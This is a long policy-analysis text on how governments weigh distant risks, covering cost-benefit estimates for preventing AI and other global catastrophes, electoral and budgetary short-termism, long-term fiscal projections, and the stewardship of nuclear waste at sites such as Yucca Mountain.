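Parfit also identified a difficulty for his own side, called the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on which couples meet and when they conceive, and any large policy changes both. Suppose a government lets AI companies race ahead, and in 2150 people live under a regime that nobody can remove. Under stricter rules, different people would have been alive in 2150. If their lives are worth living, the people under the regime cannot say the lax policy made them worse off, since they would not otherwise exist. Extinction raises a similar puzzle, because people who never exist cannot suffer the loss.

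Parfit thought this made no moral difference. In his view, an outcome in which people live badly is worse than one in which other people live well, even if it is worse for nobody. This view ranks the outcomes, but it may not establish what we owe to anyone. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen uses the non-identity problem to question whether the great value of the far future creates a duty to put it first. He also rejects the "Stakes Principle", which holds that when enough is at stake, we ought to do whatever is best. On that principle, moral limits on harming some people to help others would carry little weight, and so would a parent's freedom to favour her child.

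The people a catastrophe would kill are a simpler case, since many of them already exist.

### What the living alone would justify

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley base their case on those deaths. They think the longtermist argument "overshoots" as a guide for democracies. A government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would accept extreme costs for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed colonies whose residents were trained to rebuild civilisation, and it would soon lose most voters' support.

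Instead, Shulman and Thornley run a standard US cost-benefit test. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, out of a population of under nine billion. They then propose a ten-year package against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion, and assume it would reduce the risk of global catastrophe that decade by 0.1 percentage points. Their most cautious calculation has three steps:

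1. Each American has at least a 5/9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the package saves about 181,500 of 330 million American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, a 7% discount rate reduces it to $646 billion.

The package passes a cost-benefit test even if the government pays all the costs up front. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans alive in 2025, and the benefits to them alone, $517 billion, would be enough for it to pass. Shulman and Thornley think it is more realistic that the package would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With a cut of that size, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits come to about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

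The assumed cut in risk is the weak point. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but it is still a judgement. They also combine three dangers, and AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, so the package might pass a cost-benefit test even if the AI part achieved nothing. However, on their most cautious values, the AI part would justify spending $10 billion if it lowered the risk by only about one chance in 65,000.

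In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI separately. He models a typical person who divides her income between consumption and safety and faces a single extinction risk after ten years. In his baseline, the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything on safety. Spending a full year's GDP would cut it by a quarter, and no amount of money could cut it by more than half. He values a life at $10 million, about 180 years of consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

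The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The share is large because lives are worth so much compared with income. Avoiding a 1% risk to a life worth $10 million is worth $100,000, which is more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%, although he does not claim that was the right amount.

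Jones also ran ten million simulations with different inputs, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the other third it was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. His model gives a rough test for whether to spend anything at all:

ξ × T × WTP > 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate, and T is the number of years of spending. WTP is what people would pay to eliminate the whole removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, WTP would fall to 0.06 and the result to 0.3, so the best budget would be zero.

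Adding one future generation the size of the present population raises the baseline budget from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The same addition lowers the share of simulation runs with a zero budget from 33% to 15%. Concern for later people therefore matters when the danger is small or hard to reduce, but most of Jones's scenarios justify spending without it. Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that the US should spend at least 1% of GDP, or over $310 billion a year. Nobody knows whether that much money could be spent usefully on AI safety, and Jones's value for ξ is an assumption.

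### A $4 trillion example and its limits

A programme that cut the chance of all 340 million US residents dying in a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would save 340,000 lives in expectation, not counting any future people. Those lives are worth $4.0 trillion at the Department of Transportation's main value for 2021, $11.8 million a life, and $2.4 trillion to $5.6 trillion across its full range of $7 million to $16.5 million. Raising the value to $13 million, a rough allowance for inflation since then, gives $4.4 trillion, or about 14% of a year's US GDP.

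The result may mislead because officials derive the value of a life from small risks. Economists observe, for instance, how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs, and the changes in risk they study are often around one in 10,000. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to avoid a risk of that size, together they would pay $13 million to save one life on average. Our programme reduces each person's risk by ten times as much, so by the same arithmetic each person would pay $13,000. Many people could manage that over a decade. For a cut of ten percentage points, each person would have to pay $1.3 million, which few people have.

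Willingness to pay must therefore level off as the risk grows. Jones's model partly allows for this, because giving up consumption hurts more when people have less. But we don't know what people would pay to prevent everyone from dying at once. They might pay more than the separate values suggest, since each person would also lose their children, their friends and anyone who might remember them.

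As with discounting, errors in the probabilities could matter far more. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Even if these estimates are right, an official still needs to know how much of the risk her programme would remove.

### Does talk of the far future crowd out present harms?

The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch and the Brussels think tank CEPS are among those who object that talk of the far future diverts attention from harms AI is already causing. A person who has lost her benefits because of a faulty algorithm needs a remedy this year, and legislators have limited time.

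Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses "deep hype" for promises of civilisational change set so far into a vague future that nobody can check them now. He argues that these promises keep investment flowing and make regulation seem obsolete, leaving private companies as the supposed guardians of humanity's future. Companies do gain when officials judge them by what they might do for humanity in 2100 instead of what their products do today. But Belsunces Gonçalves groups longtermists with people who reject democratic regulation of technology. That description does not fit Shulman and Thornley, who want elected governments to do more and say longtermists should respect their fellow citizens' preferences.

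In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether concern about AI catastrophe displaces concern about immediate harms, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and Britain. Reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. This is some reassurance about public opinion, though concern about catastrophe may still crowd out immediate harms in lobbying and parliamentary timetables. The objection is also weaker when the case for safety rests on protecting people already alive.

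### When concern for people favours speed

Some people invoke future generations to argue for faster AI development. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whom Belsunces Gonçalves discusses, looked forward in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) to a world of 50 billion people or more, and then to settling other planets. By longtermists' arithmetic, this is a weak reason to hurry. If humanity could last a million years, a ten-year delay would lose about 0.001% of its future. Waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points.

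The case for developing AI quickly is stronger if other risks are high and AI would end them. If the background risk of catastrophe is 20% a century, a ten-year delay carries about a 2% risk, so waiting reduces the total risk only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than that. Jones notes that Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell have made a similar argument for growing quickly through the "time of perils".

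Counting only people alive today can give a stronger reason to build superintelligence quickly. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy if the risk of it killing everyone were below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth about 40 years. This threshold depends heavily on a cure for ageing. If AI added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to 33%.

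In Bostrom's later models, safety research reduces the risk over time. Waiting is often the best choice in these models, usually for less than ten years, and for many inputs the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He says the analysis does not imply any particular policy.

Few people would trade the 40 years they can expect to live for a 3% chance of 1,400 years, even though that chance has an expected value of 42 years. Some of Bostrom's models account for this by reducing the value of extra years as life gets longer, and he finds that high risks are often still worth accepting. Haggstrom, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly a case for rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. *The AI Dilemma*, an earlier paper by Jones, also found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality.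 Houlden (2024) extended that paper by adding the options of pausing for safety work and of growing without advanced AI, and found that these options weaken the case for accepting high risks.

### What each view implies for planning

A government that accepted strong longtermism would plan without an end date. It would treat lock-in as seriously as extinction and delay AI for even a small gain in safety. It would also build shelters from which a few survivors could restart civilisation, although these would save hardly anyone now alive. A government that gave each later generation a little less weight would plan for several generations and accept fewer sacrifices.

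Counting only people alive today shortens the planning horizon to about a lifetime, but on Shulman and Thornley's figures the US should still spend much more on preventing catastrophe than it does. They expect a policy on this basis to reduce existential risk almost as much as a longtermist one, because the best measures protect both present and future people, and each further measure achieves less. For example, suppose an engineered virus has a 10% chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance of ending civilisation, which makes a combined risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of risk, and then halving the other removes only another quarter of a point.

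For refuges, Shulman and Thornley propose that governments count what citizens are willing to pay on moral grounds. An average of $5 a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion annually. A test that counts deaths would miss a lock-in that left people comfortable, so planning for that risk depends most on concern for future generations.

Planners who accept Bostrom's assumptions would aim for advanced AI to arrive early, but they would have to establish the power to pause at the last stage of development before reaching it. Those who worry most about diverting attention from present harms would prioritize people AI has already harmed and ask companies for commitments that regulators can check within a few years.

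A government that expects a serious risk of AI catastrophe within decades should act to prevent it, even if it answers only to living voters. The value it already places on saving a life when it funds road safety would justify spending on prevention, unless it thinks the risk is very small or that the money would barely reduce it.

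## How do elections and budgets shorten government planning?

Living voters have good reason to want protection from catastrophe, but they may not reward the government that provides it. Suppose a minister who faces an election in two years is considering a flood barrier that would cost £2 billion and take six years to build. Households would notice the tax rise at once, but the barrier would open under a later government, which would take the credit. If the barrier then held back a storm, nobody could point to the houses that would have flooded without it. If the minister built nothing and the storm came, whoever was in office could win credit by visiting the victims and sending them money.

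Voters would give a government at least as little credit for preventing an AI disaster. If a rule kept a dangerous model off the market, they would see a delayed product but no disaster to compare it with.

### Votes for relief, none for preparation

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for this pattern in American elections. For about 3,100 counties, they combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending records and estimates of disaster damage. Relief spending included payments to farmers for ruined crops, and preparedness spending included flood control. They estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with each kind of spending over the three years before an election. They compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings, so that a county that always votes Republican or floods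 every spring would not distort the result. They also adjusted for recent damage and the party's previous vote in the county.

Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote in a county, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

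Preparedness spending seems to have been much better value. A 1% increase over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and was associated with a 0.105% fall in damage in the next cycle, worth about $49 million, or more than $7 for each dollar spent. After allowing for later cycles, 4% interest and the gradual decay of what was built, Healy and Malhotra put the total return at about $15 per dollar. The estimate is imprecise. Their standard error gives a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 for the first-cycle return, though even the low end is above break-even. The estimate is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably do less good because agencies tend to fund the most urgent ones first.

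Whether this behavior should be called short-termism depends partly on its cause. Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations and found little support for the obvious ones. Voters did not reward projects that started and finished within one presidential term, as they should have if the problem were that benefits arrive under a later president. Relief in election year won about as many votes as earlier relief, which suggests that voters were not remembering only the last few months. The recipient did matter, because relief gained votes when it went directly to individuals, while collective relief, such as clearing debris, gained none.

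So voters may prefer a cheque to a public good, whenever the cheque arrives. It is unclear from the data whether they would also reward preparedness spending that came as a cheque, because only 0.4% of it went to individuals. Preparedness budgets were also only around a dollar per person in most election cycles, and many voters may never have known about the spending. Under any of these explanations, a president seeking re-election has the same incentive.

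A disaster can make prevention popular for a while. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The two surveys asked slightly different questions, but that hardly explains such a large drop.

A more recent policy brief, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness and could win votes by funding it. This need not contradict the county results, because voters can sincerely favour flood defences when a survey describes them and still not know on election day that their county got any. If so, politicians who publicise prevention have more to gain than the older spending figures suggest.

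### Borrowing before elections

Governments might also manage the economy to win elections. In *The Political Business Cycle* (1975), the economist William Nordhaus modelled a government whose voters have short memories. The government lowers unemployment before an election, and the resulting inflation comes afterwards, when voters have years to forget it before they vote again. Nordhaus compared unemployment before and after elections in nine countries between 1947 and 1972. He found a marked cycle in Germany, New Zealand and the United States, but little sign of one in Britain, Canada, Japan or Australia.

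In *Political Budget Cycles in New Versus Established Democracies* (2005), Adi Brender and Allan Drazen used data from 68 democracies between 1960 and 2001 and found that deficits tended to rise in election years. But the pattern disappeared when they excluded countries in their first few elections after becoming democracies. They suggest that voters in older democracies have the experience and the published figures to recognise when a government is overspending before an election. In a later paper, *How Do Budget Deficits and Economic Growth Affect Reelection Prospects?* (2008), they found that election-year deficits did not help leaders win re-election anywhere, and hurt their chances in developed countries and older democracies.

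Elections do not always make governments squander the future, because voters can punish a short-sighted policy if they can see it. Newspapers report the deficit, but a neglected dam is much harder to see. A government can therefore keep its total borrowing steady while it moves money from maintenance to things people notice. Drazen and Marcela Eslava found a shift towards voter-friendly spending before elections in Colombian towns (*Electoral Manipulation via Voter-Friendly Spending*, 2010). Neglect of AI safety would also be hard to see, because few voters could tell whether a government's testing programme was any good.

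### Governments that charged early

Some governments have nevertheless asked voters to pay early for benefits that would come much later. Alan Jacobs studied pensions because the trade-off there is unusually clear. A government can raise contributions now and build up a fund, or wait and charge the next generation of workers more.

In 1997, Canada's federal government and most provinces agreed to raise pension contributions for a benefit that would arrive mainly after 2020. In the mid-1990s, the Canada Pension Plan took 5.6% of covered pay, split between workers and employers. Its chief actuary projected that the rate would have to reach about 14% by 2030 as the population aged. The 1997 agreement raised the rate to 9.9% by 2003, an extra C$430 a year on every C$10,000 of covered pay, and the surplus was to be invested. The Liberal government that made the change won the elections of 1997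 and 2000.

Several things made it easier. The provinces had to consent, so no single government took all the blame, and the opposition was divided between several parties. A new board, at arm's length from ministers, would invest the money, which gave workers some reason to believe that later politicians would not spend it. The actuary's projections gave everyone the same fairly reliable estimate of what delay would cost.

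In 1983, the US Congress shored up Social Security, the federal pension system, only when it was months from being unable to pay full benefits on time. Congress brought forward tax rises, began taxing some benefits and raised the retirement age from 65 to 67, phasing in the higher age so slowly that the first people affected had 17 years' notice. Ronald Reagan signed the law and won 49 states the next year. The law built up a large reserve for later pensions, but it also prevented late cheques within the same term. No comparable fix has followed, and the AEI, a Washington think tank, reports that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's budget forecaster, expects the retirement fund to run out of reserves in 2032.

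Pensions are a favourable case for long-term policy because actuaries know roughly how many 70-year-olds there will be in 2050, and contributors expect to collect the benefits themselves. Preventing an AI catastrophe has neither advantage, since experts disagree about the danger and contributors would receive no payment in return. The pension cases are still relevant to AI because they show that elections alone did not stop these governments from acting.

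### Impatient or distrustful?

Jacobs and Scott Matthews ran a survey experiment to try to separate voters' impatience from their distrust of government promises (*Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, 2012). They gave different Americans different versions of a costly policy, varying how soon the benefits would come. Support was lower when the benefits came later, but much of the drop came from doubt that they would ever arrive, and impatience explained much less.

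In *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017), the same pair found that support for public investment also depends on which institution would manage it. People were more willing to pay when they trusted that institution to deliver. The survey questions were hypothetical, so respondents could approve of a tax without having to pay it. Still, the results fit the Canadian case, where the money went to an independent board.

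Impatience and distrust call for different remedies. Impatient voters need some benefit before the next election, or a policy that costs them little. Distrustful voters need a promise that is hard to break, such as a separate fund or a rule that a later government could repeal only in public. Their distrust is also a reasonable response to broken promises, as when three governments promise to repair the same dam and spend the money elsewhere.

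### Where the budget stops counting

Even ministers who aren't worried about voters need their plans to pass through a budget, and budget officials count costs over a limited number of years. In the United States, this budget window is usually ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) publishes a baseline projection of taxes, spending and debt over the next decade if current laws stayed in place, and Congress judges a bill's cost by how it would change that baseline.

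Suppose a measure raises $10 billion a year for ten years and then costs $15 billion a year for thirty. Over the ten-year window, it appears to bring in $100 billion. Discounted at 3%, the ten years of revenue are worth $85 billion today and the thirty years of costs are worth $219 billion, so the measure loses about $133 billion. Prevention usually works the other way, costing money first and saving it later.

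| How officials count it | Raises 10 a year, then costs 15 a year ($ billion) | Costs 10 a year, then saves 15 a year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 years, no discounting | +50 | −50 |
| First 10 years, no discounting | +100 | −100 |
| All 40 years, discounted at 3% | −133 | +133 |
| All 40 years, discounted at 7% | −24 | +24 |

The first measure loses money at any discount rate below about 9%, which is higher than the rates people ordinarily argue for. Yet a legislator who needs $100 billion to pay for a tax cut could use it, while one who proposed the second measure would have to find $100 billion elsewhere.

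Congress has passed measures that bring revenue forward into the budget window and reduce it afterward. In 2006, it lifted an income limit so that richer Americans could move retirement savings into accounts where they paid tax on the money immediately and withdrew it tax-free later.

Senate rules bar a bill passed through reconciliation, the procedure that lets a majority pass a budget bill without 60 votes, from adding to deficits after the budget window ends. This encouraged Congress to write tax cuts that expire. It passed large temporary cuts in 2001 and 2017, and later extended most of them. Because a current-law baseline assumes that temporary measures end on schedule, it can show lower future deficits than people expect. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, or CRFB (2026), estimates that federal debt would reach 131% of GDP in 2036, instead of the CBO's 120%, if Congress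 extended the latest temporary provisions and revived some health insurance subsidies, and if the government lost certain tariffs in court. The Supreme Court has since ruled those tariffs illegal.

Britain plans over a shorter period. Its independent forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), looks five years ahead. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October Budget, runs to 2031–32. The government's main target is for tax revenue to cover day-to-day spending in the third year of the forecast, and the OBR expects it to meet this target in 2029–30 with £15 billion to spare. The Budget's measures add £8 billion to borrowing in the current year and £4 billion in the next. They reduce borrowing only from 2029–30, by an average of £7 billion a year. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) describes all its policies as "fully funded over the forecast", but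 that claim does not cover the years after 2031–32.

The £15 billion margin dominates British budget debates, although forecasters cannot measure it that precisely. According to the OBR, annual borrowing could be £40 billion higher if productivity growth were half a percentage point lower than forecast. The target is always for the third year, so it also moves forward with each new forecast, and a chancellor can keep promising restraint two or three years away. In its statement *OBR fiscal risks report* (2026), the centre-left think tank IPPR argues that the rules reward "short-term headroom" and penalise investment. The UK government (2025) expects the increase in public investment it announced in autumn 2024 to raise GDP by a little over 0.4% after ten years and by 1.4% after fifty. Almost all the cost comes early, but most of the gain comes long after the target year.

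There is a reasonable case for a short window, because without one ministers could pay for a giveaway today with savings they claimed for 2060. Even near-term plans for restraint are unreliable, since British governments have tended to spend more in the later years of a forecast than they first told the OBR they would. But uncertainty is a poor reason to ignore costs that a law itself creates, like the $15 billion a year in our example. Officials could apply the rule to the first ten years and publish the later costs beside them.

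### Promises that cost nothing yet

Cash accounting records money when it is paid or received, so a government can take on a large obligation without adding to this year's deficit. If it promises a new civil servant a pension, the cost appears forty years later. If it sells a profitable public company, the sale price is recorded as income, but the lost future profits are never recorded as a cost.

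Accounting rules can hide large future costs, as British student loans show. Ministers knew that many graduates would never repay in full, but before 2019 the deficit did not include the expected losses until the government wrote off the loans, up to thirty years later. In 2019 the national statisticians began counting these losses at the time of lending, which raised the measured deficit by more than £10 billion a year even though the loans had not changed. Britain's current debt target goes further and includes all the financial assets and liabilities in the national accounts.

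A contingent liability is a cost that falls due only if a particular event happens. Suppose a government guarantees £10 billion of loans to a power company that has a 2% chance of defaulting each year. The chance of a default within a decade is about 18%, so if a default meant losing the whole sum, the expected cost would be about £1.8 billion before discounting. Cash accounts record no cost unless the company defaults, so the guarantee would probably appear free for the whole decade. Since a reform in 1990, American budget officials have had to estimate such costs for federal loans and loan guarantees in advance and count them when the government makes the commitment.

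That works for signed commitments, but governments also pay for things they never promised to cover, as many did when they rescued banks in 2008. Disaster relief is partly like this, and preparedness spending could have reduced the risk that led to the $3 billion a year in American relief. If someone used AI to bring down a national power grid, the government would have to pay for the recovery. But it has given no guarantee for accountants to value, so a budget official comparing two AI policies would probably treat the one with the higher chance of disaster as no more expensive than the other.

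### Projections that look further ahead

Official forecasters do look beyond the budget window. The CBO also publishes a thirty-year outlook, in which federal debt reaches 175% of GDP by 2056, according to CRFB's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*. The OBR looks fifty years ahead, most recently in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026). It projects that if policy stayed roughly as it is, British public spending before debt interest would rise from 40% of GDP in 2030–31 to 49% in 2075–76, mainly because of health care and pensions, while revenue would stay at about 41%. Debt would be on a clearly unsustainable path by the late 2040s.

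Britain could end the fifty years with debt no higher than 95% of GDP by permanently tightening its budget by 3.8% of GDP from 2031–32, about as much as it will then raise from corporation tax. If it waited until the early 2050s, it would have to tighten by 8%. Debt in the 2070s would be the same either way, but waiting would let people who retire before 2050 avoid the cost and roughly double the yearly burden on those who come after. The OBR thinks waiting would cost even more than this, because growing debt would probably raise interest rates.

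The Treasury must reply to the OBR's report, but nobody has to act on these projections, and the Treasury's fiscal targets depend on the five-year forecast. In April 2026 a House of Lords committee urged the OBR to keep trying to raise interest in its long-term work, which suggests that few politicians read it.

They have some reason for caution, because the results are very sensitive to assumptions. The tightening Britain needs ranges from 1.1% of GDP to over 8% across the scenarios. The low figure depends on governments raising income tax thresholds only in line with prices for half a century, by which time a full-time worker on the minimum wage would be paying the higher rate. The projected population in fifty years' time fell by around ten million between the 2024 and 2026 reports. The OBR accepts that its scenarios are not forecasts, but argues that acting early is still far cheaper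 than acting late. Debt becomes unsustainable in almost every scenario, so the disagreement is mostly about how much to do.

Generational accounting asks who will pay. Alan Auerbach, Jagadeesh Gokhale and Laurence Kotlikoff proposed it in 1991 as an alternative to the deficit. For each birth cohort, they add up the taxes its members will pay over the rest of their lives, subtract the benefits they will receive and convert the result to a present value. Somebody must eventually pay for everything the government buys, so:

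net taxes of people not yet born = future government purchases + net debt − remaining net taxes of people now alive

All the terms are present values. Suppose purchases come to $60 trillion, net debt is $30 trillion, and people now alive will pay $70 trillion under current law. People not yet born must pay the remaining $20 trillion. Analysts spread that amount across later cohorts, allow for economic growth, and compare the result with what a baby born today would pay. If today's baby faces a lifetime bill of $200,000 and the next generation faces the equivalent of $300,000, current policy is shifting costs to later generations. The retirement-savings trick would show up clearly. If the later tax breaks all went to people now alive, the measure in our example would cut their remaining taxes by $133 billion and add the same amount to the bill for those not yet born.

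The White House budget office published generational accounts in the early 1990s and then dropped them. The results depend heavily on the discount rate, and they assume that current law holds for everyone alive while people not yet born pay the whole shortfall, which no government would attempt. The accounts also leave out most of what one generation gives the next, so a generation that borrows to build a railway looks selfish even though its grandchildren will use it. They record only money that passes through the treasury, so the loss of political freedom under a regime that later generations could not remove would not appear.

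### AI in the official projections

American forecasters treat AI mainly as a source of growth. In the summary of its February 2026 outlook, the CBO mentions AI once, as a reason for productivity to rise faster while an ageing population holds back the labour supply. The AEI puts the assumed boost at 0.1 percentage points, which would make output about 1% higher after a decade if it applied every year. The CBO's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy and the Federal Budget* (2024) describes wider possible effects, including changes in tax revenue and in spending on benefits, but does not forecast them.

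The Trump administration assumes that the economy will grow by 3% a year instead of the usual 2%. The Washington Examiner's *Can AI avert the impending federal budget crisis?* (2026) suggests that AI is a significant part of the reason. Combined with higher tariffs and lower interest rates, the faster growth lets the administration project that the deficit will halve over ten years, while others expect it to double. A government that counts on AI to reduce its deficit has a budgetary reason to oppose anything that might slow AI down.

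The OBR treats AI as both a source of growth and a risk to tax revenue. Its central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade, within a range from under 0.1 to 0.8. AI is also one reason it models a scenario in which productivity grows faster for fifty years. In that scenario, debt ends up lower than in the main projection by about 120% of GDP, but only if later governments leave much of the extra revenue unspent. If they keep spending at a constant share of GDP, as Britain roughly has for the past fifty years, most of the improvement disappears.

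AI could reduce British tax revenue by shifting income from wages, which are taxed at an average of about 46%, to profits, which are taxed at about 27%. The OBR modelled a deliberately extreme scenario in which AI replaces so much labour that wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP to 20% by 2075–76, with profits making up the difference and GDP unchanged. This would cost the Treasury 3.8% of GDP a year, coincidentally the same as the immediate fiscal tightening it already needs. The OBR notes that governments might respond by changing the taxes. It also lists higher unemployment, the cost of retraining and profits moving abroad among the possible dangers.

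AI is less prominent in the five-year forecasts used to judge whether a British budget meets its targets. The contents list of the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) includes boxes on energy prices, welfare and water companies, but none on AI. The forecast may still reflect AI's effect on productivity, and the OBR discussed AI and unemployment in its March outlook.

All of these scenarios are fairly ordinary. In the OBR's most optimistic estimate, AI would raise yearly growth by less than one percentage point, leaving it far below the 10% that some AI forecasters imagine. Its worst AI scenario is a revenue shortfall of a kind familiar to finance ministries. The scenarios are ordinary because the OBR bases them on the past. Its productivity scenarios draw on earlier eras of British growth, and its scenario with repeated economic shocks reflects how often such shocks have struck in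 recent decades. This is sensible for projecting pension costs, but it leaves out any outcome that has never happened before, whether an enormous boom or a catastrophe.

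## How have institutions looked after hazards that last for centuries?

Spent nuclear fuel will stay dangerous long after today's governments are gone. Hazard stewardship is the continuing duty to contain, monitor and pay for a hazard that outlasts those who made it. American power reactors have produced about 97,000 tonnes of spent fuel, according to the US Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Disposal*, part of its budget request for 2027. Most of it is still at the reactor sites, a quarter of which no longer have a working reactor.

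### Bury it or watch it

A country can bury its waste so deep that nobody has to watch it, relying on rock and metal to contain it, or keep it where people can inspect and retrieve it. Supporters of the second approach call it rolling stewardship. It relies on each generation to train the next, hand over the money and records, and replace whatever has worn out.

People who favour burying nuclear waste doubt that institutions will last. A surface store needs guards and repairs for thousands of years, and a single long war or economic collapse could interrupt them. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, warned in 1995 that later societies, whose "structural stability should not be presumed", might neglect such stores. It also thought it wrong to leave the work to people who never used the electricity.

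Supporters of continuing care reply that burial takes choices away from future generations. Engineers may later learn to make the waste harmless, or may want to use it as fuel, but filled tunnels would make it hard to reach. They might also discover a leak too late. Between 1967 and 1978, Germany put about 126,000 drums of less-radioactive waste in Asse, a disused salt mine. Water later began to seep in, and since 2013 German law has required the operator to remove the drums, which will take decades and cost billions of euros.

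Asse was a poor site, so it is weak evidence about burial in good rock, but it shows that experts can choose badly. Some countries combine the two approaches. French law requires a deep repository to stay reversible for at least a century, so that later generations can change the plan before the repository is sealed. In practice, the disagreement is often about when to stop watching. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has been cautious about relying on long-term oversight since 1985, when its general standards for repositories barred designers from counting on guards or other active controls for more than 100 years after disposal.

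### Yucca Mountain

In 1982 the US Congress chose to bury the spent fuel from nuclear power plants. Power companies would pay a fee into a Nuclear Waste Fund, and the federal government would start taking the fuel by 31 January 1998. The law set out a process for choosing two sites, but in 1987 Congress named a single candidate, Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert about 100 miles from Las Vegas. It used a last-minute amendment to a budget bill, with little debate, according to the National Research Council's *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000), a study by the government's scientific advisers.

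EPA's 2001 safety standard for the site covered 10,000 years. During that time, a person living nearby was to receive no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year from the repository, about a twentieth of what an average American gets from natural sources. The National Academy of Sciences had already advised EPA that stopping at 10,000 years had no scientific basis. It said the highest doses might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after burial, and that the geology was stable enough to model for about a million years. The Department of Energy, which would run the repository, called a much longer period "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable".

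Nevada sued, and a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2004), struck down the 10,000-year limit because Congress had ordered EPA to follow the Academy's findings and EPA had not done so. The court did not decide how far ahead a government should look.

The revised rule, EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), kept the 15 millirem limit for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem from then up to one million years. EPA argued that 100 millirem is the internationally accepted limit for public exposure today, and that there is no consensus about what we owe people so far in the future. The later limit is 6.7 times as high, but still very protective by the standards of public finance. The UK Treasury's 0.5% rate of pure time preference reduces the weight given to a person's welfare by the same factor in about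 380 years.

Nobody has decided whether Yucca Mountain meets the standard. The Department of Energy applied for a construction licence in June 2008, but Nevada's opposition has kept Congress from funding the project since 2010 (Bowen and Ponangi, *How an Amended DOE Contract for Nuclear Waste Will Affect New Reactors*, 2026). Regulators resumed part of their review between 2014 and 2016, then ran out of money (Washington Examiner, *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste*). Donald Trump asked Congress for funding three times in his first term, then signalled in 2020 that he would abandon the site. The law still names Yucca Mountain, and Bloomberg Government's *DOE’s Wright Says He’ll Work With Congress on Nuclear Waste Law* (2026) reports that the energy secretary expects to work with Congress on revising the law. The department now gets $12 million a year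 to guard and maintain the site, manage the fund and administer its contracts.

The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary* shows that the fund held $51.4 billion in September 2025. Power companies had paid in $21.8 billion, interest and other gains had added $37.3 billion, and the department had spent $7.5 billion on the first repository. The balance would not pay for the whole project, which the department estimated in 2008 would cost $96.2 billion, according to AIP's *Funding Mechanism Vital to Yucca Mountain Construction* (2008). But the immediate obstacle is that Congress has to vote before anyone can spend the money, so saving in advance did not protect the project from annual politics.

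Taxpayers are paying for the delay, because the government owes the power companies damages for missing its 1998 deadline. In 2024 it expected to pay another $37.6 billion to $44.5 billion. The companies stopped paying the fee in 2014, after a court ruled that the government could not keep collecting it without a disposal programme.

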